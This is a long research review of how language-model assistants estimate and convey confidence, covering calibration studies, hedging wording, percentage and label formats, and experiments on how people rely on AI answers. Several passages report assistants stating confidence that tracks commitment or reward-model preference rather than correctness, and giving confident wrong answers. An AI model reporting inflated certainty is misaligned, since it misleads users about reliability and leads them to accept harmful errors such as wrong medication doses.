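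Corrections of this kind change the confidence scores but usually not their order, so they don't improve discrimination. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, from 0.386 to 0.154 on a test of common misconceptions. The AUC, which measures discrimination, stayed at 0.794.

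Recalibration also assumes that new questions resemble the old ones. Two studies suggest that this assumption can fail badly, even within one family of models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a chart-reading quiz and 41 questions about financial documents. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked the Ultra version to forecast which open mathematical problems it would solve.

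| Task | Average stated confidence | Share correct or solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | 0.8 points |
| Questions on financial documents | 98.5% | 82.9% | 15.6 points |
| Forecasting success on open maths problems | 61.7% | 10.3% | 51.4 points |

A developer who checked the model only on charts would see no need for a correction. People asking about financial documents would then see 98% confidence on answers that were right 83% of the time. The true gap on the documents is probably somewhat smaller, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". The maths result is extreme because the model gave its forecasts before attempting the problems, and had picked only problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving.

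Changing the language can have a similar effect. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in English and in African languages. In English, stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally well calibrated. In the African languages, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. Both are very poor. A developer who tested only in English would not know that the choice of method mattered.

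### Results for recent models

The best models can be well calibrated on some tasks. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including spatial puzzles, exact calculations and questions that only someone who had visited a place could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. But five models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was among the newer models.

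Calibration also seems to be improving rapidly. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most of the models it tested in June were overconfident, one by 29 points. In the July group, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points.

However, averages like these are of little use for judging a particular answer. On the financial questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90% or above (it answered each question three times), so recalibration could do little more than replace 98% with 83% on every answer. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more. Answers in its top confidence bin had an average confidence of 94.5% and were right 94.8% of the time, although accuracy in that bin fell to 88.9% when Sánchez mixed the relevant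 documents with irrelevant ones.

The maths forecasts, by contrast, were useless as probabilities but had some value for ranking problems, with an AUC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had given itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and only five of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use the forecasts to decide what to try first.

Newer models still make confident mistakes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) used GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol to detect false or unsupported statements in AI-written text. The models' wrong verdicts, like their right ones, were most common at the highest level of confidence. Since calibration varies so much from task to task, a developer of a health assistant needs calibration measurements for the health questions its users ask. Hu and colleagues want calibration results to be a standard part of benchmark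 reports, which would at least give developers a starting point.

### Confidence as commitment

A model's reported confidence may also measure something other than its chance of being right. In a two-stage experiment published in June 2026, Kumaran first had models answer a question and rate their confidence, without telling them about the second stage. Each model was then shown its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which would send it to a fictitious user, or to abstain with "I don't know". Four models that answer directly, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, took MMLU-Pro and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, took the same two tests and two harder ones.

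A model's confidence ratings predicted whether it would stand by its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating scale, the AUC averaged 0.16 higher for standing by the answer than for correctness. In the models that answer directly, the 0–100 ratings had an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.68 for correctness. Token probabilities, after temperature scaling, had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness, and on average they predicted whether the model would stand by its answer about as well as they predicted correctness.

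The gap could arise simply because a model commits whenever its confidence passes some threshold. Confidence would then predict commitment very well even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran took the direct-answer models' ratings on a scale of verbal labels and removed the part that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted commitment, with a median AUC of 0.64, but its median AUC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. This is fairly strong evidence that the ratings contain something unrelated to whether the answer is true. The test is less conclusive for reasoning models, because their token probabilities are a poorer measure of the evidence, although the original gap also appeared in 15 of 16 comparisons for those models.

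In Gemma 4 31B, internal activity also predicted commitment to an answer better than correctness, with AUCs of about 0.94 and 0.66. This activity was measured just after the model answered, before it was told that it would have a choice. So when a chatbot reports 90% confidence in a dose of labetalol, a patient would naturally take it to mean that nine in ten such answers are right, but the number may be closer to a measure of how committed the chatbot is to its answer.

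### Wording that matches the estimate

Assistants mostly express doubt in words, and the wording may not match the model's internal confidence estimate. Wording is faithful if it sounds as confident as that estimate, whether or not the answer is true. Yona and colleagues (2024) measure faithfulness by giving each claim two scores from 0 to 1. The confidence score comes from repeated answers, as described above. The decisiveness score is how probable a reader would think the claim is from its wording alone, as judged by a second model.

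faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a chatbot writes: "Labetalol treats high blood pressure. The usual starting dose is 500 mg." Both sentences have a decisiveness of 1. If the model's confidence is 1 in the first and 0.4 in the second, the gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0 and 0.6, and faithfulness is 0.7. Adding "I'm not at all sure, but" to the second sentence could lower its decisiveness to about 0.4 and raise faithfulness to about 1, even though the dose would still be wrong.

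In 2024, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models almost never hedged unless told to. On a test of whether a model's wording matches the consistency of its answers, they scored close to 0.5, the score for always sounding certain when every level of confidence has equal weight. Instructions to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, but the models often hedged on answers they gave consistently and sounded sure of answers that varied.

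Liu and colleagues found much the same in 2025 with 16 models and ten sets of questions. Instructions worked better when they described the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. On questions about mostly obscure people and things, GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score was 0.57 with a plain request for hedging and 0.75 with these instructions. Two established methods for bringing confidence into line with the facts cut faithfulness to below 0.3. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on their own answers, after adding hedges that matched how much those answers varied.

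In May 2026 Liu and Cohan tested 13 models and found little support for the idea that a model uses hedges such as "probably" in its own consistent way, which users could learn. They calculated the average confidence behind each of a model's hedges on one set of questions and used it to predict the confidence behind the same hedges on other sets. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 11 points on new questions of the same kind and by 26 points on other kinds. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, at 8 and 12 points, but its hedges were close together in meaning and their order often changed from one task to another. A user who learned what "probably" meant in a model's answers about history could easily misread it in an answer about medicine.

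Users learn only the model's confidence estimate from its wording, even when that wording is perfectly faithful. Yona and colleagues (2026) explain that "I am confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. They call the errors that remain "honest mistakes" and think that only better knowledge can remove them.

The same limit applies to every other format. If a model gives 500 mg as the starting dose of labetalol in all 21 answers, a percentage, a hedge or a coloured highlight based on that agreement will present the dose as safe. A format can lose information from the estimate, for example by turning both 62% and 88% into "fairly confident", but it cannot add any. To warn the patient about this dose, the assistant would need other evidence, such as the leaflet in the box.

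## Hedging in words

A hedge is the simplest way for a chatbot to express doubt. It fits into sentences the chatbot is already writing, and people usually find words more natural than numbers. But a word such as "likely" covers a wide range of probabilities. In NATO's 2016 standard for intelligence reports, "highly likely" means a probability above 90%, and "likely" means 60% to 90%. Under that standard, a "likely" answer could have anywhere from a 10% to a 40% chance of being wrong.

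Readers' interpretations widen the range further. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, also gives its probability words official meanings. When the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked members of the public what those words meant, their answers tended to be closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Studies of this kind have found poor agreement even when readers had the official definitions in front of them. People may not notice the problem, because how well they think they have communicated is unrelated to how well they actually have.

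These differences can change what a person does. Suppose two patients read that a dose is "probably safe", and one takes this to mean a 60% chance that it is safe and the other a 90% chance. By the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile, the first should check if the harm from an unsafe dose is more than 2.5 times the effort of checking, and the second only if it is more than 10 times.

### How people respond to confident and doubtful phrases

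Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how people respond to phrases that express certainty or doubt. They collected the phrases from nine 2023 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They then asked 25 Americans about the capitals of little-known countries and showed them only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". Participants had to decide, mostly from this wording, whether to rely on the unseen answer or look it up later.

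Participants relied on nearly 90% of the confident phrases and chose to look up about 90% of the doubtful ones. They also relied on nearly 90% of plain statements such as "The answer is", so people treat an answer without a hedge much like an explicitly confident one. This is a problem if models leave out hedges by default, as the models of 2023 did. When the researchers told those models to express their certainty, 47% of the confident answers to four-option questions were wrong, as were 68% of the doubtful ones. Confident answers were therefore more likely to be right, but people would still have relied on many wrong ones. Current models make far fewer mistakes, but there is no obvious reason why people would now read a plain statement differently.

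Models sound so sure partly because of how they are trained. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Zhou and colleagues tested one publicly available reward model and found that it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and doubtful phrases −1.86. In the human ratings used to train it, doubtful language was slightly more common in the answers that people had rejected. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may also sound sure because, once they have stated an answer, they go on to write whatever text best fits it. According to research summarised in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), models are less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario is severe or the user sounds anxious, so a frightened patient may hear less about the odds than a calm one.

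People can learn what an assistant's phrases mean if they find out afterwards whether it was right. Zhou and colleagues had three more groups of 25 people play 50 rounds with feedback. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer instead scored nothing. When every confident answer was right and every doubtful one was wrong, participants made the right choice 97% of the time.

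For another group, five of the first 20 answers were confident but wrong, and the wording was accurate after that. These participants made the right choice in 76% of the early rounds, about the same as the 75% (15 of 20) they would have scored by following the wording exactly. Relying on every confident answer was also a sensible strategy, since two-thirds of those answers were right. Once the wording was accurate, this group still made the right choice only 86% of the time, compared with 98% for the third group, which had instead seen five correct answers with needless hedges. A few false assurances may therefore do more lasting harm than a few unnecessary hedges, although with only 25 people per group, the size of the difference is uncertain.

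### The same phrase in different settings

*REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of trivia game to show why measuring once how people respond to "I'm pretty sure" would not give developers a very reliable guide to using the phrase. Individuals interpret such phrases fairly consistently but differ widely from one another, so each participant played with more than one AI agent, and the researchers compared each person's responses across agents. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants.

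In one study, two agents both used moderately confident phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's". One agent mixed these with very confident phrases and the other with doubtful ones. People relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when they came from the doubtful agent. Making an assistant hedge more may therefore make people rely more on its "pretty sure" answers. However, only 40% of participants wanted to work with the doubtful agent again, compared with 74% for the confident one.

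People also relied on answers about mathematics more often than answers about law. The rates were 58.5% and 49.6% for moderately confident answers, and 14.6% and 7.3% for doubtful ones. The researchers suspect this is because people think of AI as a kind of calculator. Adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" made the agent seem much warmer but raised reliance by less than two points on average.

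Translating a hedge can weaken it. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, who answered half of the trivia questions in English and half in their other language. French and German speakers responded to hedges similarly in both languages, but Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese. Hedging is more routine in Japanese, so a reader may reasonably take a hedge as ordinary politeness.

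GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also hedged more in Japanese than in English. When the researchers asked it to include a phrase showing its certainty in every answer, 59% of those phrases were doubtful in Japanese, compared with about 4% in English. Despite the extra hedging, readers relied on confident phrases more often in Japanese (79% against 66% in English), and those phrases were wrong more often (15% against 11%). Multiplying the two rates gives a 12% chance that a confident answer in Japanese is wrong and the reader relies on it, compared with 7% in English. A developer who tested an assistant's hedges only on English speakers would miss this difference.

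### "I'm not sure, but" and "It's not clear, but"

Participants in the trivia games saw no actual answers, sources or reasoning. The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues was more realistic. In September 2023, 404 American crowdworkers answered eight yes-or-no questions that a quick web search would not immediately settle. The AI's replies, half of them wrong, came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and included links to sources. Participants could also use any other resources.

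One group saw the replies without hedges, and another had no AI. For the other two groups, half of the replies began with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No". One of these groups saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of the reply was identical. The researchers measured willingness to use the system on a scale from 1 to 5.

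| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers | Willingness to use the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |

The first-person hedge lowered agreement and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points compared with the AI that never hedged. It also made people less willing to use the system, although they rated it no less competent or honest. The impersonal hedge had no statistically significant effect on any of the three measures. A developer who wants both accuracy and repeat customers would therefore face a trade-off with "I'm not sure, but". It is hard to tell from this experiment whether "It's not clear, but" avoids that trade-off or is too weak to have much effect.

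People without the AI did at least as well as any group that had it, partly because the AI was wrong half the time by design and partly because people used it instead of looking things up. People without the AI reported searching the internet on about 93% of questions. Those who saw unhedged replies reported searching on 19%, and took 1.6 minutes per question instead of 2.1. Hedges led people to search somewhat more. In the first-person group, people reported searching on 34% of questions when the reply had a hedge and 23% when it did not.

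Kim and colleagues also looked separately at the questions the AI got right and those it got wrong. They had not planned this analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory, so it provides weaker evidence than the main results.

| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
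| First-person group: replies without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: replies with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group: replies without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group: replies with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The two kinds of hedge seem to have worked differently. The impersonal hedge helped people catch errors only in the replies that contained it. When a wrong reply had no hedge, people in that group did no better than those whose AI never hedged (32.8% against 33.0%). People in the first-person group caught more errors even in replies without a hedge (43.6%), and they did not reject more of the correct replies. Perhaps seeing "I'm not sure" a few times reminded them that the system could be wrong. That effect would be very useful, but each group had fewer than 100 people, who saw only two wrong replies of each kind, so the difference could easily be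 chance.

When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. People who saw "It's not clear" were more likely to blame conflicting information or a hard question (52% against 41%). Users who attribute the uncertainty to the AI's limitations have a good reason to look elsewhere, while those who attribute it to the information or the question might think that nobody knows. A few people in these groups thought that the AI hedged to avoid legal responsibility, or that it had instructions not to give medical advice. Somebody who believes this has little reason to treat a hedged answer as more doubtful than any other.

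### When a hedge is worth adding

The split results and the earlier formula for overall accuracy allow two rough calculations about AI systems that are right more or less often than half the time. Kim and colleagues did not make these calculations.

The first asks how accurate an AI that never hedges must be before people are better off with it than without it. Let *p* be the share of its answers that are right. People do better with the AI if:

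88.5*p* + 33.0(1 − *p*) > 77.9*p* + 64.7(1 − *p*)

Having the AI raises people's accuracy by 10.6 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 31.7 when it is wrong. These effects cancel out when *p*, the share of questions the AI gets right, is 31.7 ÷ (10.6 + 31.7), or about 75%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, people would answer about 86% of questions correctly, compared with 77% on their own. The finding that people did better without the AI is therefore weak evidence about a modern assistant that is right on most medical questions.

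The second calculation shows when to hedge a particular answer. If *e* is the chance that the answer is wrong, a hedge improves accuracy on average when *e* × (accuracy gained on wrong answers) is larger than (1 − *e*) × (accuracy lost on right ones).

| | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when the AI is right | 3.0 points | 11.7 points |
| Gain when the AI is wrong | 8.4 points | 15.2 points |
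| Break-even chance of error | about 26% | about 43% |
| Net effect at a 5% chance of error | −2.4 points | −10.4 points |
| Net effect at a 30% chance of error | +0.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Net effect at a 50% chance of error | +2.7 points | +1.8 points |

On these figures, if an assistant is 70% sure of a labetalol dose, adding "I'm not sure, but" would do slightly more good than harm, while adding "It's not clear, but" would do harm.

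Both calculations assume that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI, which, as noted earlier, is doubtful. Small changes in the data would also move the thresholds a lot. For example, if the true loss from a first-person hedge were six points instead of three, the hedge would break even at a 42% chance of error. In the planned analysis, accuracy did not differ significantly between hedged and unhedged replies within either group. The thresholds suggest that hedges suit quite doubtful answers, but they are too uncertain to use as settings for a real product.

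They also treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong dose is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the break-even chance of error falls to about 3% for the first-person hedge and 7% for the impersonal one. A health assistant could then reasonably use the first-person hedge on answers it is 95% sure of, even though this would lead people to reject more correct answers.

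### Matching the words to the model's confidence

A rule about when to hedge is useful only if the assistant can identify its doubtful answers and users can understand its hedges. Steyvers and colleagues tested the second condition. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Some participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. For the others, the researchers varied the stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of the explanation (long, short or none).

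With all three models, each step down in stated certainty clearly lowered readers' confidence. So people can follow a simple scale of three phrases, at least in English and when they see all three repeatedly. But readers were also more confident after long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after the bare phrase. Their ratings were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with the bare phrase (0.57). Because length raises confidence, a one-line hedge at the top of a long, fluent reply may lose part of its effect.

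Telling a model to sound unsure can also change its factual claims. In one question, a moving cart hits a second cart and sticks to it, and the model has to say what the two then have in common. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. But when told to express low confidence, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Putting the hedge in a separate sentence and leaving the explanation unchanged would be safer.

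The earlier finding about wording that matches the model's confidence comes from the same data. Steyvers and colleagues simulated such wording by keeping only the cases where the explanation happened to match the model's confidence, such as a "not sure" explanation for a low-confidence answer or a "sure" one for a high-confidence answer. Readers' ratings had better calibration and discrimination in these cases. The researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to make the match work well, which could exaggerate the improvement, but they report similar results with other cut-offs.

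Matched wording did not help readers answer the questions themselves. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. The results may differ from those of the medical experiment because these participants had only the model's reply and their own knowledge. In the medical experiment, people who doubted a reply could open its links or search the web, and many did.

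Choosing the right answers to hedge is a separate problem for the assistant. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this with a puzzle in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. They showed 210 people in the United Kingdom recorded conversations in which a person who cannot see the pieces tells GPT-4.1 which one to place, for example "the pink spiral". Several pieces might fit the description, and the model had picked the wrong one about 64% of the time. Participants said whether they would accept the move or do something else, such as ask the AI to explain. Different groups saw different messages from the AI about the same moves.

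| The AI's message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With the description, and a hedge on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With the description, and a hedge whenever the model's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Precise descriptions helped a lot, even without hedges, because people could compare them with what they had asked for. Adding hedges to the wrong moves helped even more and made people reject only a few more right moves. But the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges, which no real assistant could do.

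Placing the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty gave worse results than the description alone. Acceptance of right moves fell by 18.5 percentage points and acceptance of wrong moves by only 6.9. By the same arithmetic as before, that is worthwhile only if more than about 73% of moves are wrong, and even this very unreliable system was wrong less often than that. The problem was placement, since the wording was the same as in the well-placed hedges. On the moves in the experiment, the model's uncertainty had an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance.

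The hedges in this test were therefore placed practically at random, and a system with better discrimination should do better. Across a larger set of moves, the model's uncertainty was somewhat more informative, with an AUC of 0.65 for GPT-4.1. A "rejection" also meant only that a participant asked the AI to explain a move, which takes a few seconds and might well have led them to accept it. Still, Poelitz and colleagues show that people can end up worse off when they notice hedges and act on them.

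### Hedging as a matter of tone

People may respond to a hedge as a tone of voice, not only as information about a particular answer. Xu, Song and Lee found signs of this in a 2025 experiment in which 156 people played Codenames, a game of guessing which words on the table a one-word clue refers to, with help from an AI. The AI expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty produced the highest trust and satisfaction and the best performance, regardless of the AI's accuracy.

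If users treated hedges purely as information, they would want more of them from an inaccurate AI and fewer from an accurate one. Medium hedging worked best in both cases, which suggests that it also made the advice more agreeable or encouraged people to think along with it. The game may also have favoured medium hedging, because a clue such as "ocean" could point to several words. "It could be" is a natural way to discuss such a clue, while "I'm sure" sounds rash and "I really don't know" doesn't help. The experiment doesn't show that medium hedging would be best for a question with a correct answer that somebody can look up, such as a dose of labetalol.

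Hedging might make wrong advice more persuasive if it makes advice more agreeable. Nguyen and Do raise this possibility in *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, after an experiment with economics students in Hanoi. The students answered one multiple-choice question about an English text after reading a reply by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that argued for a wrong option. Of the 49 who read an assertive version, 45% chose the right answer. Of the 30 who read a hesitant version, with words such as "perhaps" and "not fully certain", 30% did. In the assertive group, 35% chose the option the AI recommended, compared with 40% in the hesitant group.

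Nguyen and Do suggest that hesitant language may have come across as intellectual humility, which made the AI seem more trustworthy. But neither difference was statistically significant. The groups were so small that the hesitant version could plausibly have lowered accuracy by as much as about 36 percentage points or raised it by as much as about 7. The experiment also used a single question, and students assigned themselves to groups by clicking the top item in a shuffled list. The results give good reason to doubt that a hedge always helps, but only weak evidence that it can backfire.

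The hesitant reply given to the students also contained a complete argument for the wrong option, written to mislead, and they could check it only against the difficult text they had started with. In the medical experiment, people who read "I'm not sure, but" had links to follow and often did their own searches.

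## Percentages, labels, ranges and graphs

A number is more precise than a hedge but often harder to interpret. A reader who sees "30%" has to know what it is 30% of, and one who sees a range or a graph has to find the part that matters for their decision.

### One forecast in five formats

Suppose a self-employed courier is about to have a minor operation and asks an assistant whether two weeks off work will be enough. The assistant estimates a 70% chance that it will. The table shows five ways to present this invented forecast.

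| Format | What the courier sees | What the courier has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "There is a 30% chance that you will need more than two weeks." | Know what the percentage refers to |
| Label | "Two weeks should be enough. Confidence: high." | Guess how high "high" is |
| Frequency | "Of 100 people like you, 30 need more than two weeks." | Judge whether those people really are similar |
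| Range | "There is an 80% chance that you will need between 9 and 17 days." | Work out the chance of needing more than 14 days |
| Dot plot | Twenty dots along a timeline, each standing for a 5% chance | Count the dots after day 14 |

Turned on its side, the dot plot would look roughly like this:

| Days off work | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 6–8 | ●● |
| 9–11 | ●●●●● |
| 12–14 | ●●●●●●● |
| 15–17 | ●●●● |
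| 18–20 | ●● |

Suppose the courier can pay £60 now to have somebody on standby, and will otherwise lose a £400 job if the recovery takes more than two weeks. Paying is worthwhile if the chance of a long recovery is above 60/400, or 15%. The courier can tell from the percentage, the frequency or the dot plot that paying is worthwhile, because 30% is well above 15%. The range shows only that a long recovery is quite possible. The label is worse, because it gives the courier no reason to pay. If the developer counts anything above 60% as "high", a 70% chance of recovery within two weeks gets the same label as a 95% chance, although the courier should pay in the first case and not in the second.

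The dot plot also works for other deadlines. If the job were three days later, the courier would count only two dots, or 10%, and would not pay. A percentage calculated for two weeks applies only to that deadline. But a percentage fits into a sentence and can be read aloud, while a dot plot needs a screen and a reader who knows what the dots mean.

### What people take "85% confident" to mean

The percentage in the courier's forecast comes with a sentence explaining it. A bare "85% confident" under an answer is much easier to misread, and the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed did not agree on what it meant. Anyone who thinks it means the system has already checked its answer will probably check less themselves.

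Most of the eight participants still preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. Several thought a label was enough for a simple question but wanted a number for a complicated or important one. Others found percentages vague because nobody had explained how the system calculated them. One participant said that confidence could help determine "how much research I should put in myself", which is similar to the earlier rule for deciding when to check.

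People rarely ask for this information, though. In the survey of 1,000 American AI users, nearly 95% said they checked chatbot answers at least some of the time, most commonly by looking for more information online. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common methods. People also cared less about knowing how uncertain the chatbot was when less was at stake. While 79% thought this was important for health questions, 59% thought so for everyday questions such as recipes and trips, and 42% for games and entertainment.

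A developer could prevent some misreadings by replacing "85% confident" with "Of 100 answers like this one, about 85 are right". The new wording makes it clear that about 15 such answers are wrong, and it keeps users from thinking that 85% of the text is accurate. The developer would need records of past answers to support the claim.

### Labels and percentages in a large experiment

Warren and colleagues then tested the formats on 5,151 American adults. Each participant viewed one screenshot of a chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer was about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking labetalol. Some participants saw the answer alone. Others saw it with a "high confidence" or "low confidence" label, the same words in a more prominent bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). The remaining two groups saw it with source icons, either alone or with a sentence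 expressing confidence or doubt. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated their trust again.

Before people knew the truth, they trusted the chatbot slightly more with labels than with percentages, by 0.13 standard deviations. Source icons also produced more trust than percentages, by 0.16 standard deviations. If trust ratings follow a normal distribution, a gap of 0.13 means a random person from the label group would trust the chatbot more than a random person from the percentage group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. No format produced significantly more or less trust than showing no indicator.

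Percentages came last, which is odd because most of the interviewees had preferred them. Perhaps this is because half of the percentage group saw "30%", which may be more alarming than "low confidence". If so, the lower trust would count in favour of percentages, since people should be wary of an answer with a 30% chance of being right. The reported comparison combines the high and low versions, so we can't tell from it whether this explanation is correct.

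The level of confidence had a small effect too. Across the four formats that expressed confidence, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Both averages are above the middle of the scale, so a low-confidence indicator did not lead most people to think the answer was wrong. People trusted the answer about labetalol less than the other two. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators work less well for medical questions, but the effect of confidence level on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics.

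Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences in trust between formats were no longer significant. By the same calculation as before, there was then about a 91% chance that a random person who had seen a right answer would trust the chatbot more than one who had seen a wrong answer. This shows how much accuracy matters to people, but it is weak evidence against confidence indicators, because they are meant to help users before they know whether an answer is right, and someone asking about a dose may never find out.

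The experiment also measured only impressions of a screenshot. Participants had no decision to make and could not open the sources. The researchers paired high and low confidence with right and wrong answers alike, so participants could not have used the indicators to judge accuracy. The results suggest that one glance at a label or percentage changes opinions very little, but they don't show whether a reliable percentage would help someone make a decision.

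### Whether confidence scores improve decisions

An older experiment did measure decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 American census earned more than $50,000 a year, using details such as age, education and occupation. The AI was a simple statistical classifier, not a chatbot. Participants made a prediction, then chose between it and the AI's. They gained 5 cents for a right answer, lost 2 cents for a wrong one, and saw the correct answer after each of 40 rounds. Half also saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people.

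People who saw the AI's confidence scores chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, and perhaps slightly less often when it was below 60%. People who didn't see the scores relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. But the scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final decisions.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by comparing people's answers with the AI's. People were right about 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. When its confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so there were few answers to change. When its confidence was low, the question was hard for people too, so their own guesses were no better than the AI's answer.

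Even the ideal user described earlier would therefore have followed the AI every time, so showing the scores could not have led to better decisions than always following it. But a patient who can ring a pharmacist has a better alternative to the AI's answer, and a low score is a good reason to ring one.

The later paper *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) reported a more favourable result from two large preregistered experiments. People made more accurate decisions when they saw good information about the AI's uncertainty with its prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. Different visual formats worked about equally well. Zhang and colleagues had only 36 people with confidence scores and 36 without, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement. But people don't always use a confidence score when they have other information. In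 *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, while the quality of its explanation made a substantial difference.

### When the percentage is wrong

Those experiments used confidence scores that were well calibrated or close to it. Real assistants' scores are often too high, so it matters whether users notice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. After ten practice photographs without feedback, only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem,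 while most thought the confidence was appropriate.

In a second experiment, another 126 people were told before practice whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and during practice they learned which answers were right. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. The table compares the two experiments. "Gain" is the rise in accuracy from people's first answers to their final ones, in percentage points.

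| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, no warning | Gain, no warning | Advice adopted, with warning | Gain, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 | 44.9% | 7.0 |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57.0% | 11.9 | 58.8% | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 | 46.1% | 8.0 |

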